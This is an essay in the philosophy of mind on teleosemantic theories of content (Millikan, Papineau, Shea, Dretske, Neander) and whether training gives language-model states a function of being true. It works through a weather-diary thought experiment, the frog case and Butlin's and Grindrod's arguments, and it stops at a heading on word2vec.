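# Selected-function theories of content and whether training gives neural networks states that are supposed to be true

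## Background on content, functions and the training of networks

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about how one thing can represent another. A belief, a bee's dance and a road map all represent something, and each can misrepresent it. On these theories, what a state represents depends on functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. A state represents rain, roughly, because natural selection or learning gave it a function it can perform properly only when it is raining. The philosophers Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske developed early versions in the 1980s, with animals and people in mind.

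Neural networks raise the same issue. A network's inner states develop through training rather than being written by hand. Training gradually changes the network in whatever direction improves its score, which looks at least somewhat like selection. Could training give some inner state the function of matching the facts, so that the state is wrong, and not merely unusual, when it fails to match them? If so, a language model can have something false inside it in much the way that a person can have a false belief; otherwise, any error lies in how people read the model's output.

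### Content and error

The content of a state is what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the thought that blossoms are forming. A theory of content has to explain why this thought is about blossoms forming, and not about the sun shining or about nothing at all. Content also determines when a state is correct. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, puts this in terms of truth conditions. The thought that Elvis Presley once visited Paris is true if he did and false if he did not. A state misrepresents when its content does not match how things are, and many philosophers hold that a state that could never misrepresent would not represent anything.

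Correlation alone leaves no room for error. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* explains that the philosopher Paul Grice used the term "natural meaning" for cases such as smoke meaning fire, or spots meaning measles. Natural meaning cannot be false. If a child's spots come from an allergy, they never meant measles, and the only mistake is the doctor's. By contrast, the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" still means that Colleen has measles even when she is well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out.

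One could still try to explain a state's content by its causes. On the crudest version, a state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox, and it causes the state that cats usually cause in her. Intuitively, Joan is mistaken. But because a fox caused the state, the crude theory implies that its content is something like "a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan right. The theory would count any other apparent error as correct for the same reason. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and causal theorists have not agreed on how to separate the causes that determine content from the others.

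Counting only the usual cause does not solve the problem, as an example from Papineau shows. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, which makes other monkeys look up. Suppose (Papineau does not claim that this is so) that they call very readily, and that clouds and airplanes set off the vast majority of calls. This would make good biological sense, since looking up needlessly takes little effort and missing an eagle may be fatal. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps the monkeys only when an eagle is there, and so most of the calls would be false.

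The same problem arises in machine learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) distinguishes the engineer's sense of "representation", an internal encoding that a model can use, from the philosopher's, which requires an account of what determines the content. An activation that goes up when the input shows a dog may also go up with certain patterns of light, and with horses in bad light. The correlation does not determine which of these the activation represents.

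*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I*, a LessWrong dialogue about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), describes an activation that goes up for horses and also for cows at night. It might be an accurate detector of horses-or-cows-at-night, or a horse detector that is sometimes wrong. Correlational methods cannot tell these apart, and the dialogue suggests asking what training optimized the activation for. One commenter replies that we don't need to talk about purpose, because the activation is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, for instance about what a flashlight would show. That is a useful test, but a prediction must have content before it can be bad, so we still need to explain what gives the prediction its content.

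### Functions and direction of fit

A heart pumps blood and makes a noise. *Function and Teleology* argues that only the pumping explains why there are hearts, because natural selection kept them for pumping and the noise was a by-product. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, meaning an effect that explains why selection kept or copied items of that kind. The philosopher Larry Wright gave a general formula in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) reports: the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. The heart's noise is a consequence of the heart's being there, but the heart is not there because it makes noise, so making noise is not its function. Supporting glasses is not a function of noses for the same reason.

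Something can have a function of this sort and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because of what such glands did in the past. Even frequent failure is compatible with having a function. Nearly all sperm die without fertilizing an egg, but fertilizing eggs is still their function. Teleosemanticists hope to explain misrepresentation in terms of malfunction. They regard both as descriptive facts that imply nothing about what anyone ought to do.

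Many theorists hold that learning, like evolution, can confer functions. Without that assumption, the question about training networks could hardly arise. Some rival accounts of function do not depend on history. For Robert Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole system. This suits an engineer who wants to know what a component does. But on this account, a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate blood lacks the function of circulating blood, so it has not malfunctioned. Cummins accepts this result, but anyone who wants functions to explain error has to reject it.

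A thing can also have a function other than matching something. The heart, for example, has a function but isn't about anything. Some states that do have content have the function of changing the world to fit them. In Elizabeth Anscombe's example, retold in Sobel and Copp's *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (2001), a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the shopper's list but he puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in the shopping, whereas if the detective writes down butter when the basket contains margarine, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief ought to fit the world and is true or false, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains.

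Sobel and Copp doubt that the direction-of-fit metaphor can define belief and desire, but the distinction it marks still matters here. Training might give an inner state the function of producing a certain output, which would make it more like the shopper's list than the detective's record. The question is whether training also gives states a truth-directed function, which is the function of being in place only when things are as the state represents them.

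The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is an older worry about computers. If a computer only relates symbols to other symbols, it is unclear how any of them could mean something except to the people who use the machine. Similarly, someone who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would find every unexplained word defined by other unexplained words. Papineau finds a similar regress in the idea that a sentence has meaning because a mental state interprets it, since that state would need interpreting too. For Papineau the regress ends in action, as when the monkey looks up. A network that takes in only text cannot look at the world, and philosophers disagree about whether it needs to for its states to have meaning.

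### How a language model is trained

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. The units' values for a particular input are called activations. Training changes the weights, which are then fixed, while the activations vary with the input. So if anything in a network represents today's weather, it will be an activation or a pattern of activations. A language model is a network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a fuller account for philosophers.

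Training begins with pre-training on existing text, often trillions of words of it. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program looks up the one that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual token:

loss = −log P(actual token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Gradient descent then changes the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the loss, and the process repeats. The loss formula compares a prediction with a token that somebody wrote, and nothing in it refers to the weather, the past or anything else that the text describes.

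The result, a base model, continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model produces the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, stops after giving the name and the dates of both terms.

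Those later stages are called post-training. Instruction tuning comes first and uses the same loss as before, on examples of questions with good answers. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

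The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model generates a response o to a question q, and a fixed program V compares o with a reference answer a. Training raises the expected value of the reward, which *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) writes as r = V(o, a). The reward depends on whether the response agrees with the reference answer, whereas in preference tuning it depends on what people like, or on a model's estimate of it. People usually supply the reference answers too, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) notes. That paper's method further blurs the line between the stages by rewarding a model for predicting the next stretch of ordinary text.

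Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding from the pre-training loss that a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot do anything more interesting. This inference ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. Similarly, hearts exist because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but they do this specifically by pumping blood. Finding out whether a network has parts with specific jobs of this kind requires examining trained networks.

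Researchers have two main ways of studying the information in a network's activations. The first is a probe, usually a small classifier trained to read a feature off the activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that feature, as smoke carries information about fire. The second is an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and test whether the output changes to match. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased the information about number from a model's activations and found that its grammatical agreement got worse. The model had been using that information, which a probe alone could not have shown.

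### The weather diary

To illustrate the disagreements, suppose a reporter keeps a weather diary. Each day's entry has notes on the clouds, the wind and the state of the streets, and ends with one word, "wet" or "dry". A small network predicts the last word from the notes. The diary covers 1,000 days, and it rains on 300 of them. The reporter writes "wet" on 270 of the rainy days and on 30 of the 700 dry ones, so the report doesn't match the weather on 60 days. On some of those days the reporter is mistaken about the weather, and on others the reporter knowingly writes the wrong word.

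Inside the network is a unit, U, whose activation is high on most rainy days. Whether a high activation counts as correct depends on what U's job is:

| Weather | Closing word | Days | High U, if its job is to track rain | High U, if its job is to track the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | "wet" | 270 | correct | correct |
| Rain | "dry" | 30 | correct | wrong |
| No rain | "wet" | 30 | wrong | correct |
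| No rain | "dry" | 670 | wrong | wrong |

A third possibility is that U's job is to track what the reporter believes. The reporter's belief matches the word when the reporter is sincerely mistaken, and matches the rain when the reporter knows the word is false.

The loss gives some support to more than one answer. A network that ignored the notes could do no better than give "wet" a probability of 0.3 every day, for an average loss of about 0.61. If its inner states registered rain perfectly and nothing else, it could give "wet" 0.9 on rainy days and about 0.04 on dry ones, reducing the average loss to about 0.22. Tracking rain would therefore remove most of the loss. But about three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 60 days on which rain and report differ, and on those days the training program scores the network against the reported word, regardless of whether it rained.

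A probe would probably find that U carries information about both the rain and the word, since the two agree on 940 days out of 1,000. An intervention might show that raising U makes "wet" more likely, but we would expect that on any of the three answers. These results would therefore leave open whether training has given U the job of tracking the rain, the reporter's belief or the word, or no such job.

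## How selected-function theories fix what a state represents

In the weather diary example, unit U could be tracking the rain, the reporter's belief or the closing word. A teleosemantic theory should choose among these using a rule that derives content from a history of selection. The leading theories differ on which part of that history matters. Millikan, Papineau and Nicholas Shea hold that a state's content depends mainly on how the rest of the system uses the state, while Dretske and Karen Neander hold that it depends mainly on what the state responds to or carries information about.

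These theories all rely on selected functions, but some define them more broadly than others. Neander's 1991 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, covers only the parts of organisms and only natural selection acting on genes. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) uses "proper function" more broadly, for the effects that explain why things of any type go on being reproduced, so words as well as hearts can have functions. In *The Language-Thought Partnership*, Millikan complains that readers took all proper functions to come from the selection of genes, when the functions of learned behaviors and thoughts depend on genes only indirectly. A neural network has no genes, so asking whether training gives it states that are supposed to be true requires a definition at least as broad as Millikan's.

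### Content from use

In Millikan's theory, a producer makes a representation and a consumer uses it. When a beaver (the producer) slaps the water with its tail, other beavers (the consumers) dive for cover. Diving helps them only if danger is near, and otherwise wastes time and energy. So the splash represents danger at that place and time.

To turn this into a general rule, Millikan uses the notion of a Normal condition, with a capital N because Normal conditions need not be usual ones. They are the conditions that explain how an item performed its function in the past cases that account for its being here now. For hearts, they include a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, sets out the theory as explicit definitions. Put together, they say roughly that a state R represents a condition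 S if and only if:

1. a producer has the function of helping a consumer by making R when S obtains;
2. the consumer has the function of bringing about some effect; and
3. the least detailed Normal explanation of how consumers brought about that effect mentions S.

The words "least detailed" exclude facts such as the constancy of gravity, which only a complete explanation would mention. Millikan applies the same idea to beliefs. Suppose I believe there is an umbrella in the hall closet. For this belief to help me stay dry in the way beliefs are designed to help, there has to be an umbrella in the closet. The same is true if I use the belief to work out whether Susan has returned my umbrella.

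Papineau's theory gives similar results but begins with desires. The content of a desire is the effect for which it was selected, either by evolution or by learning through reward. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with. If I want food and go to the fridge, I am acting on a state that represents food in the fridge, because food being there would guarantee that I get what I want. This is a simplification, because my success also depends on my beliefs about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and finds the content of one belief by comparing the sets that include it. Success also depends on background facts, such as gravity, about which I may have no beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that problem as unsolved.

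In 2016, Papineau gave a more general rule that also covers creatures without desires. Suppose a consumer responds to R with behavior B, and its job is to achieve some end E. Then R represents the condition that ensures B leads to E. E is the consumer's "specific function", the most immediate effect it should have as a component of a larger system. The heart's specific function, for example, is to pump blood. The heart also helps to get oxygen around the body, but a shortage of oxygen may be due to a failure of the lungs.

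Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, does without the division into producers and consumers, which is hard to draw in a highly interconnected system. Shea starts instead with "task functions". An output of a system is a task function if it meets two requirements:

- The output is robust, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions.
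- Some process has stabilized the output. This may be evolution, learning from feedback, or the output's contribution to the survival of the individual organism. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilization, but Shea sets design aside when explaining where content originally comes from, because it depends on what the designer has in mind.

A system performs its task function partly because its inner states stand in a useful relation to the world. This relation is often a correlation and sometimes a structural correspondence, where the relations between inner states mirror relations between things outside, as in a map. The content of a state is the condition it correlates or corresponds with, provided that this relation directly explains how the system performs its task.

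### Content from causes

Dretske begins with indication. A state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background conditions, the condition is certain to hold when the state occurs. Like Grice's natural meaning, indication cannot be false. To allow for error, Dretske (1986) therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating.

Dretske saw a problem with this in certain marine bacteria. Tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, draw them toward magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-free sediment they need. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into oxygenated water, which kills them. The magnetosomes misrepresent in this case if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favored indicating both, because the magnetosomes indicate the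 oxygen-free sediment by indicating the field.

Dretske's solution was to require learning. Some creatures can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so no fixed list of nearby signs would cover them all. Dretske concluded that the state must represent the distant thing itself. Philosophers dispute whether this works, and the learning requirement seems to imply that innate senses cannot misrepresent.

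*Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives learning a different role. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a lever while a tone is sounding, and some state C in its brain already indicates the tone. Conditioning makes C a cause of pressing, and does so because C indicates the tone. As Stich summarizes the theory, C then has the function of indicating the tone, and since it now helps to shape behavior, it is a belief or at least a "proto-belief". Godfrey-Smith's *Indication and adaptation* (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though in a way that suggests how to build a better theory.

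Neander's theory (2013, 2017) uses causes rather than strict indication. Sensory systems have what Neander calls response functions: selection favored them for going into certain states in response to certain things. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the theory, a sensory state R represents C, and not something nearer than C in the causal chain, if:

- selection favored the system for producing R in response to C; and
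- if selection also favored producing R in response to the nearer thing, this was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way around.

On Neander's theory, we see chairs rather than patterns of light because the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the objects that reflect it, and not the reverse. Neander offers the theory only for sensory and perceptual states. It could not cover all thoughts because, as Millikan points out, some are about things that did not cause them, such as thoughts about tomorrow.

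### The frog

The standard test case is a frog that snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Many of these are flies, which nourish the frog. A state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap. Does this state represent a fly, food, or just something small, dark and moving?

On Millikan's theory, the consumer is the prey-catching mechanism, whose function is to provide the frog with food. It succeeded in the past when food was there, so the state represents frog food. On Papineau's theory, the state represents a flying insect in a certain direction, because the prey-catching system has done its own job once the frog has caught an insect. If the insect never reaches the stomach or yields no nutrients, some other system may be at fault. Neander argues that selection cannot have favored the visual system for responding to nutrition, because frogs' eyes have never been able to detect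 it. They can detect that something is small, dark and moving, and on her view the state represents this.

If snapping is robust enough to count as a task function, Shea's rule probably gives an answer close to Millikan's, because the state's correlation with food explains how snapping has fed frogs. Dretske's 1986 theory gives the state no determinate content, assuming the frog cannot learn new ways to detect its prey. The state also does not strictly indicate food if inedible specks trigger it too, unless we count the absence of such specks as a background condition.

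Two further cases show the differences. In one, an experimenter flicks an inedible pellet past the frog. In the other, the experimenter dangles a moving scrap of meat, which the frog can digest.

| Theory | What the frog's state represents | Frog snaps at the pellet | Frog snaps at the meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | wrong | correct |
| Papineau | a flying insect | wrong | wrong |
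| Shea (probably) | food | wrong | correct |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | correct | correct |
| Dretske (1986) | nothing determinate | neither | neither |

Neander's theory allows for error when something has gone wrong inside the frog. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its state then misrepresents. Papineau thinks Neander reaches the wrong answer about the pellet because she assumes that nothing in a healthy animal can malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. This disagreement also matters for neural networks, since a network can process a misleading input exactly as training shaped it to.

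Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about creatures called kimu. The kimu are color-blind, and predators called snorf hunt them at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a state that red things trigger and that they like being in. These kimu climb hills each morning to see the red sunrise, which happens to take them away from the snorf, so the mutation spreads. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, because the kimu would eagerly join the snorf if someone planted a red flag among them, and might not recognize a snorf if they met one.

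Millikan accepts the implication. A state need not represent what causes it, since otherwise it would be hard to see how a tortoise could represent food as food, when nothing looks nutritious. Papineau adds that Pietroski's story is persuasive because we tend to assume, without being told, that the kimu have general-purpose vision, which they could also use to find apples or avoid blood. If they did, redness might well be the condition for success across all these uses. But if the state only ever causes them to avoid snorf, it is less strange to say that it represents the absence of snorf.

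I think Papineau's reply weakens the objection considerably, but it does not answer a different argument for Neander's view, which is based on the science of vision. Mainstream theories of vision explain how the brain first represents the surface features of objects and only then represents deeper properties. A theory on which the frog represents only food does not fit such explanations well. Perhaps one kind of content helps explain how vision works, and another helps explain why the resulting behavior succeeds.

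### Whether selection settles on one content

Jerry Fodor objects that a history of selection cannot determine which of several contents like these a state has. Suppose that in the frog's environment all flies are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. Then snapping at small, dark, moving things was as good for frogs as snapping at flies, and we can describe the function either way. But if the content depends on which description we choose, the theory hasn't explained content in terms of natural facts.

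One reply is that two properties can always occur together and still play different causal roles in the history of selection. A frog benefits from catching a fly because the fly is nutritious, not because it is small and dark, so Millikan holds that the frog's state represents food. Neander also appeals to causes, but to the causes of the state itself, so she holds that it represents the visible features. Both theories give Fodor a definite answer, but the answers conflict.

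A harder version of the problem does not require the two properties to coincide. Neander gives the example of antelopes in which selection favored an altered form of hemoglobin. It increased their oxygen uptake, which let them move to higher ground with richer summer pasture, and this improved their health and their chances of reproducing. Selection favored the hemoglobin for all of these effects. Likewise, the frog's detector responds to dark specks, which helps the frog catch them, and so get nutrients and reproduce. The problem is to explain why one link in this chain, rather than another, determines the content.

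Papineau tries to answer this with his notion of a specific function. The prey-catching system is responsible for catching insects, not for digesting them. One might object that the signal also belongs to a larger system for digesting prey, and could just as well represent a source of nutrients. Papineau replies that we can explain how the larger system works in terms of catching and swallowing, and need to mention the signal only when we explain how the catching works. He earlier held that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate. Others try to combine the candidate contents. Nicholas Agar proposes "small, dark, moving frog food", while Manolo Martínez argues that the state represents the natural kind whose members have all these properties, so its content is something like "fly".

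Millikan's theory also has to avoid contents that are too specific. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow standing nearby, so the frog's state might seem to represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replies that the producer must have the function of making states that match the content. To have that function for this content, it would have to be sensitive to signs of infection and crows, and the frog's visual system isn't. This reply gives the producer a larger role than Millikan's early statements of the theory suggest, and Martínez has criticized it.

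A different response is to accept some indeterminacy. Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls a theory indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for having more than one content. This need not mean that a state could represent anything at all. Suppose, crudely, that a thought represents whatever helped to cause it. A person's thought that their mother is tall might then be about her height or about visiting her for Christmas, but not about Neil Armstrong being the first man on the moon. Bergman argues that teleosemantics can tolerate indeterminacy and still do what we want from a theory of content: allow for error, make sense of behavior, and explain why representations carry information about what they represent. Bergman earlier defended accepting indeterminacy by comparing it to the vagueness of words like "bald", but now thinks that vagueness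 is most likely something different.

This seems reasonable for the frog, where little depends on the choice, but it is harder to accept for unit U. On days when the rain and the closing word differ, the choice determines whether the network has a false state or a correct forecast of a false report. If U's content were indeterminate between the rain and the word, there would be no fact about which it had.

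### States that describe and direct

So far I have treated the frog's state as a description, but it also makes the frog snap. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, named after Doctor Dolittle's two-headed animal, Millikan argues that simple representations both describe the world and direct action. When a hen finds food, she makes a call whose function is to get her chicks to come and eat, so the call directs them to do so. It performs this function properly only if there is food, so it also means that there is food here now. The chicks can act on the call directly, without forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat, and inferring that they should come.

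Millikan regards these states as more primitive than beliefs and desires, not as a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a goal, and a pure goal only if it can combine it with facts, so both require some ability to make inferences. Millikan thinks that people still have pushmi-pullyu representations. My intention to go to the shops, for example, guides what I do and also describes my future, so I can make other plans around it.

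According to Millikan, a representation is directive if it has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about what it represents. A descriptive representation is defined instead by its truth condition, which is what must hold for the consumer to perform its own functions in the Normal way by relying on the representation.

Artiga objects that the account rules out pure beliefs. If a state directs whatever effect it is supposed to make its consumer produce, and every representation has a consumer with some effect to produce, then every representation directs as well as describes. A defender of Millikan could reply that a belief has no particular effect to direct, since what it leads a person to do depends on what that person wants. But this reply would require restricting the rule that gives directive states their content.

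Philosophers have paid much less attention to directive states than to descriptive ones, as Ward (2026) complains, even though neuroscientists regularly attribute directive contents such as motor commands to the brain. A state in a neural network could have both kinds of content at once. If raising U makes the network more likely to output "wet", U may be something like an instruction, but it could still have a truth condition.

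### Contents too new for selection

Theories that base content on selected functions must explain how new thoughts can have content. Suppose John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. He may be the first person to have had this desire. If so, neither evolution nor learning can have favored it for its effects. The same is true of many beliefs.

Papineau could answer that thoughts have parts. Once some basic beliefs and desires have contents, the concepts in them have contents too, and people can combine those concepts in new ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the answer would have to be developed in detail to be convincing.

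Millikan answers that a new state can derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism that hides the animal from predators by changing its color to match its surroundings. If the chameleon sits on something that no chameleon has sat on before, its skin may turn a color that no chameleon has ever been, but that color still has the function of hiding the chameleon there and then. Millikan holds that the mechanisms that form beliefs can likewise give a function to someone's belief that persimmons cure mumps. New contents could also follow a rule, as they do in the bee dance. The dance's length and direction vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, so a dance that no bee has performed before can still represent a particular place.

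Something can have a derived function that it cannot perform. Millikan explains in *In Defense of Proper Functions* that the mechanism that produces it sometimes works in conditions that are not Normal for that mechanism, and may then produce something defective. A new belief can therefore be false from the start.

How precise a derived function is depends on the mechanism. Shea compares face recognition with classical conditioning. Infants look preferentially at faces, and plausibly have a mechanism that evolved to track individual people by their faces. When an infant learns to recognize a new person, the resulting state has the quite specific function of tracking that person. Classical conditioning is much more general. A newly learned association only has the function of tracking something useful that goes with a pattern in the input, so its content is highly indeterminate. The association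 may get a more specific function later, if it comes to guide behavior and feedback then stabilizes that behavior.

Training changes a neural network's weights and not its activations, so the activations a model computes for a sentence nobody has written before have no history of their own. Any functions they have must come from the weights, as the function of the chameleon's color comes from the mechanism in its skin. If the weights have only a very general function, Shea's point about conditioning suggests that the activations may not have determinate contents.

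### What each theory needs to know about U

If training a network counts as selection, or as learning of the right kind, then on all five theories the content of the network's states depends on the history of training. A network with the same weights that arose by pure chance would have no content on these theories, or at least none of the same kind, which many people find hard to believe. The theories differ over which facts about that history matter.

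On Millikan's theory, what U represents depends on what uses U and what training has kept that part for. Suppose a later unit responds to a high U by giving "wet" a high probability. If the later unit's function is to give a high probability to the word that follows, the simplest explanation of its past successes is that the word was "wet". We need to mention rain only to explain why the reporter wrote that word, so the theory favors the word over rain as what U represents. It would favor rain only if training had given the later unit a job whose success depended on the rain itself.

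Papineau's rule gives the same result more directly if the network's only end is to predict the word. Rain does not ensure that the word will be "wet", since the reporter sometimes writes "dry" on rainy days. But a larger network might also use U to predict whether a river rose or whether a match went ahead. As with kimu that have general-purpose vision, we would look for the condition that makes all these uses succeed, and rain would be a much better candidate. So to apply Papineau's rule, we need to know how many uses training has given U, as well as what the network's parts are and what each is for.

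Shea would ask which outputs training has stabilized, and whether the network produces them robustly. The feedback doesn't have to be something evolution favors. If someone in an experiment learns to press a key because it earns points, the points explain the habit, even if we can't explain why people want points. A reduction in the loss might play a similar role. Only the survival clause in Shea's definition mentions organisms, so the definition doesn't rule out a network that learns from feedback. We would have to determine whether U's correlation with the rain or its correlation with the word directly explains the network's success. The developers may also have designed the network to predict the word, but any content that came from this design would depend on their intentions.

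On Dretske's 1988 theory, what U represents depends on what it indicated when training strengthened its connection to the output, and on whether training strengthened the connection for that reason. Strictly, if U was sometimes high on dry days, it did not indicate rain unless the background conditions exclude those days. On Dretske's 1986 theory, it also matters whether U could come to respond to new signs. If the reporter stopped mentioning the streets and started mentioning umbrellas, and U responded to umbrellas after further training, that would be evidence that U does not just represent a fixed list of phrases. But it would not show whether U represents the rain or the word, because umbrellas are a sign of both.

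Neander's theory would have to be extended beyond its intended range to cover U, with the notes treated as a stimulus. We would then need to know what causes U to be high. The closing word can't be a cause, because the reporter writes it after the notes that the network receives. The rain can be a cause, because it wets the streets and the reporter describes them in the notes. The reporter's belief can be one too, if the reporter forms it before writing the notes. To choose between the rain, the belief and the notes, we would have to know whether training favored responding to the notes as a means of responding to something earlier in the causal chain. Of the determinate answers about what the frog's state represents, Neander's was the most superficial. For U, however, her theory excludes the closing word and leaves the rain as a candidate, whereas Millikan's and Papineau's theories favor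 the word as long as predicting it is the network's only task.

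## The case that training yields functions about text and opinion only

Several philosophers think that what Millikan's and Papineau's theories suggest about unit U also holds for real language models. They accept that training can give inner states functions, and so contents, but hold that these functions concern text and, after post-training, what people believe. On this view, a language model's inner state can still be false, but it would be false about which words tend to follow others, or about what people think, and not about the rain.

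### A task set and scored in words

The philosopher Patrick Butlin gave an early version of the argument in 2021, using OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as the main example. Butlin works out what a system's parts represent by asking what behavior the whole system is supposed to produce and what information it would need to produce it. A chatbot whose function is to diagnose patients would need to keep track of their symptoms, so it would probably have a state that represents a red patch of skin on someone's calf, even though it only exchanges text with the patient. GPT-3's function is to continue a text in a likely way, so it needs to register which words have come so far, in what order, and what usually follows such sequences. Butlin concludes that GPT-3 can represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

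For Butlin, the trouble is that nothing in GPT-3's task depends on how things are outside the text, not that it lacks eyes. Comparing GPT-3 with the frog shows how strong this argument is. Swallowing something small and dark does a frog good only if the thing is food, which is why Millikan takes the frog's state to be about food rather than dark specks. But once the reporter has written "wet", whether it rained makes no difference to the network's loss. The same reasoning therefore seems to imply that the network's states are only about words.

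One might object that people used GPT-3 to answer factual questions, a task that does depend on the world. Butlin replies that this use gave GPT-3 only an "expedient" function, meaning one that did not shape how the thing came to be. A dictionary can have the expedient function of propping a door open, though nobody made it for that purpose. Butlin holds that only functions that shaped a system can fix content, because we ascribe content to explain dispositions that earlier selection produced. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this restriction and argues that the purposes for which people deploy a model can determine what its parts represent.

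Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reports that Butlin has since changed position but doesn't describe the new view. In the closest later statement, *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models that have only been pre-trained fail the first requirement. Models fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may meet it, but they fail the second.

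If this is the revision, it leaves the argument about pre-training intact but concedes something about post-training. The concession may be smaller than it looks, because groundedness is roughly a matter of whether sources support what the model says, and the sources are usually more text. Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that Butlin has since argued that there is some evidence, though not conclusive, that language models represent their own representations. Such states would be about the network itself rather than text or opinion, but they still would not be about things like rain or rashes.

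### A language about nothing

Grindrod supports the verdict on pre-training with a thought experiment about a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A network trained on text in this language would plausibly become good at predicting the next token, and could produce new text with the same patterns. Its success could not be due to a relation between words and things in the world, because there would be none. So next-token prediction does not seem to be the kind of task that selects for such a relation.

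Suppose a computer program happens to generate 1,000 entries that match the reporter's weather diary letter for letter but aren't based on any weather. We train two networks from the same initial weights, one on each set of entries, in the same order. Gradient descent will make the same changes to both, so both will end up with the same unit U. In the network trained on the program's entries, U cannot have the function of tracking rain, since rain played no part in its history. Anyone who thinks U has that function in the other network needs to explain why the two differ.

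A teleosemanticist can reply that physically identical states can differ in content if their histories differ, and that these histories do differ, because rain was among the causes of what the reporter wrote. The thought experiment therefore shows that learning to predict tokens does not guarantee functions that involve the world. Showing that it never confers them would require a further premise, that the relevant history includes the tokens and the scores but not what caused the tokens.

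Fiction gives some support to this addition. Much pre-training text describes things that never happened. When it rains in a novel, a state that registers the rain helps to predict mentions of umbrellas and wet streets, just as it does in a newspaper report, even though no rain fell. If the network uses one state for both, the common factor in its successes is that the text describes rain. People also use their concept of rain when they read novels, and we don't conclude that the concept is about text. But they use it for other things too, such as deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and a network in pre-training has no such uses for its state.

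Grindrod denies that pre-training gives a network the kind of function that would connect its inner states with things outside language. This is compatible with models learning more than surface patterns. Statistical analysis often uncovers variables that nobody labeled in the data, and there is good evidence that networks encode parts of speech, which expressions refer to the same thing, and some aspects of word meaning.

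Grindrod also doubts that fine-tuning could give a model's states content. GPT-3 beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks without any fine-tuning, and it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure determined whether states have content. This part of the argument is weaker now, because fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Grindrod concludes only that a theory of mental content is the wrong place to look for the meaning of the models' outputs, not that the outputs are meaningless.

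### What word2vec's vectors represent

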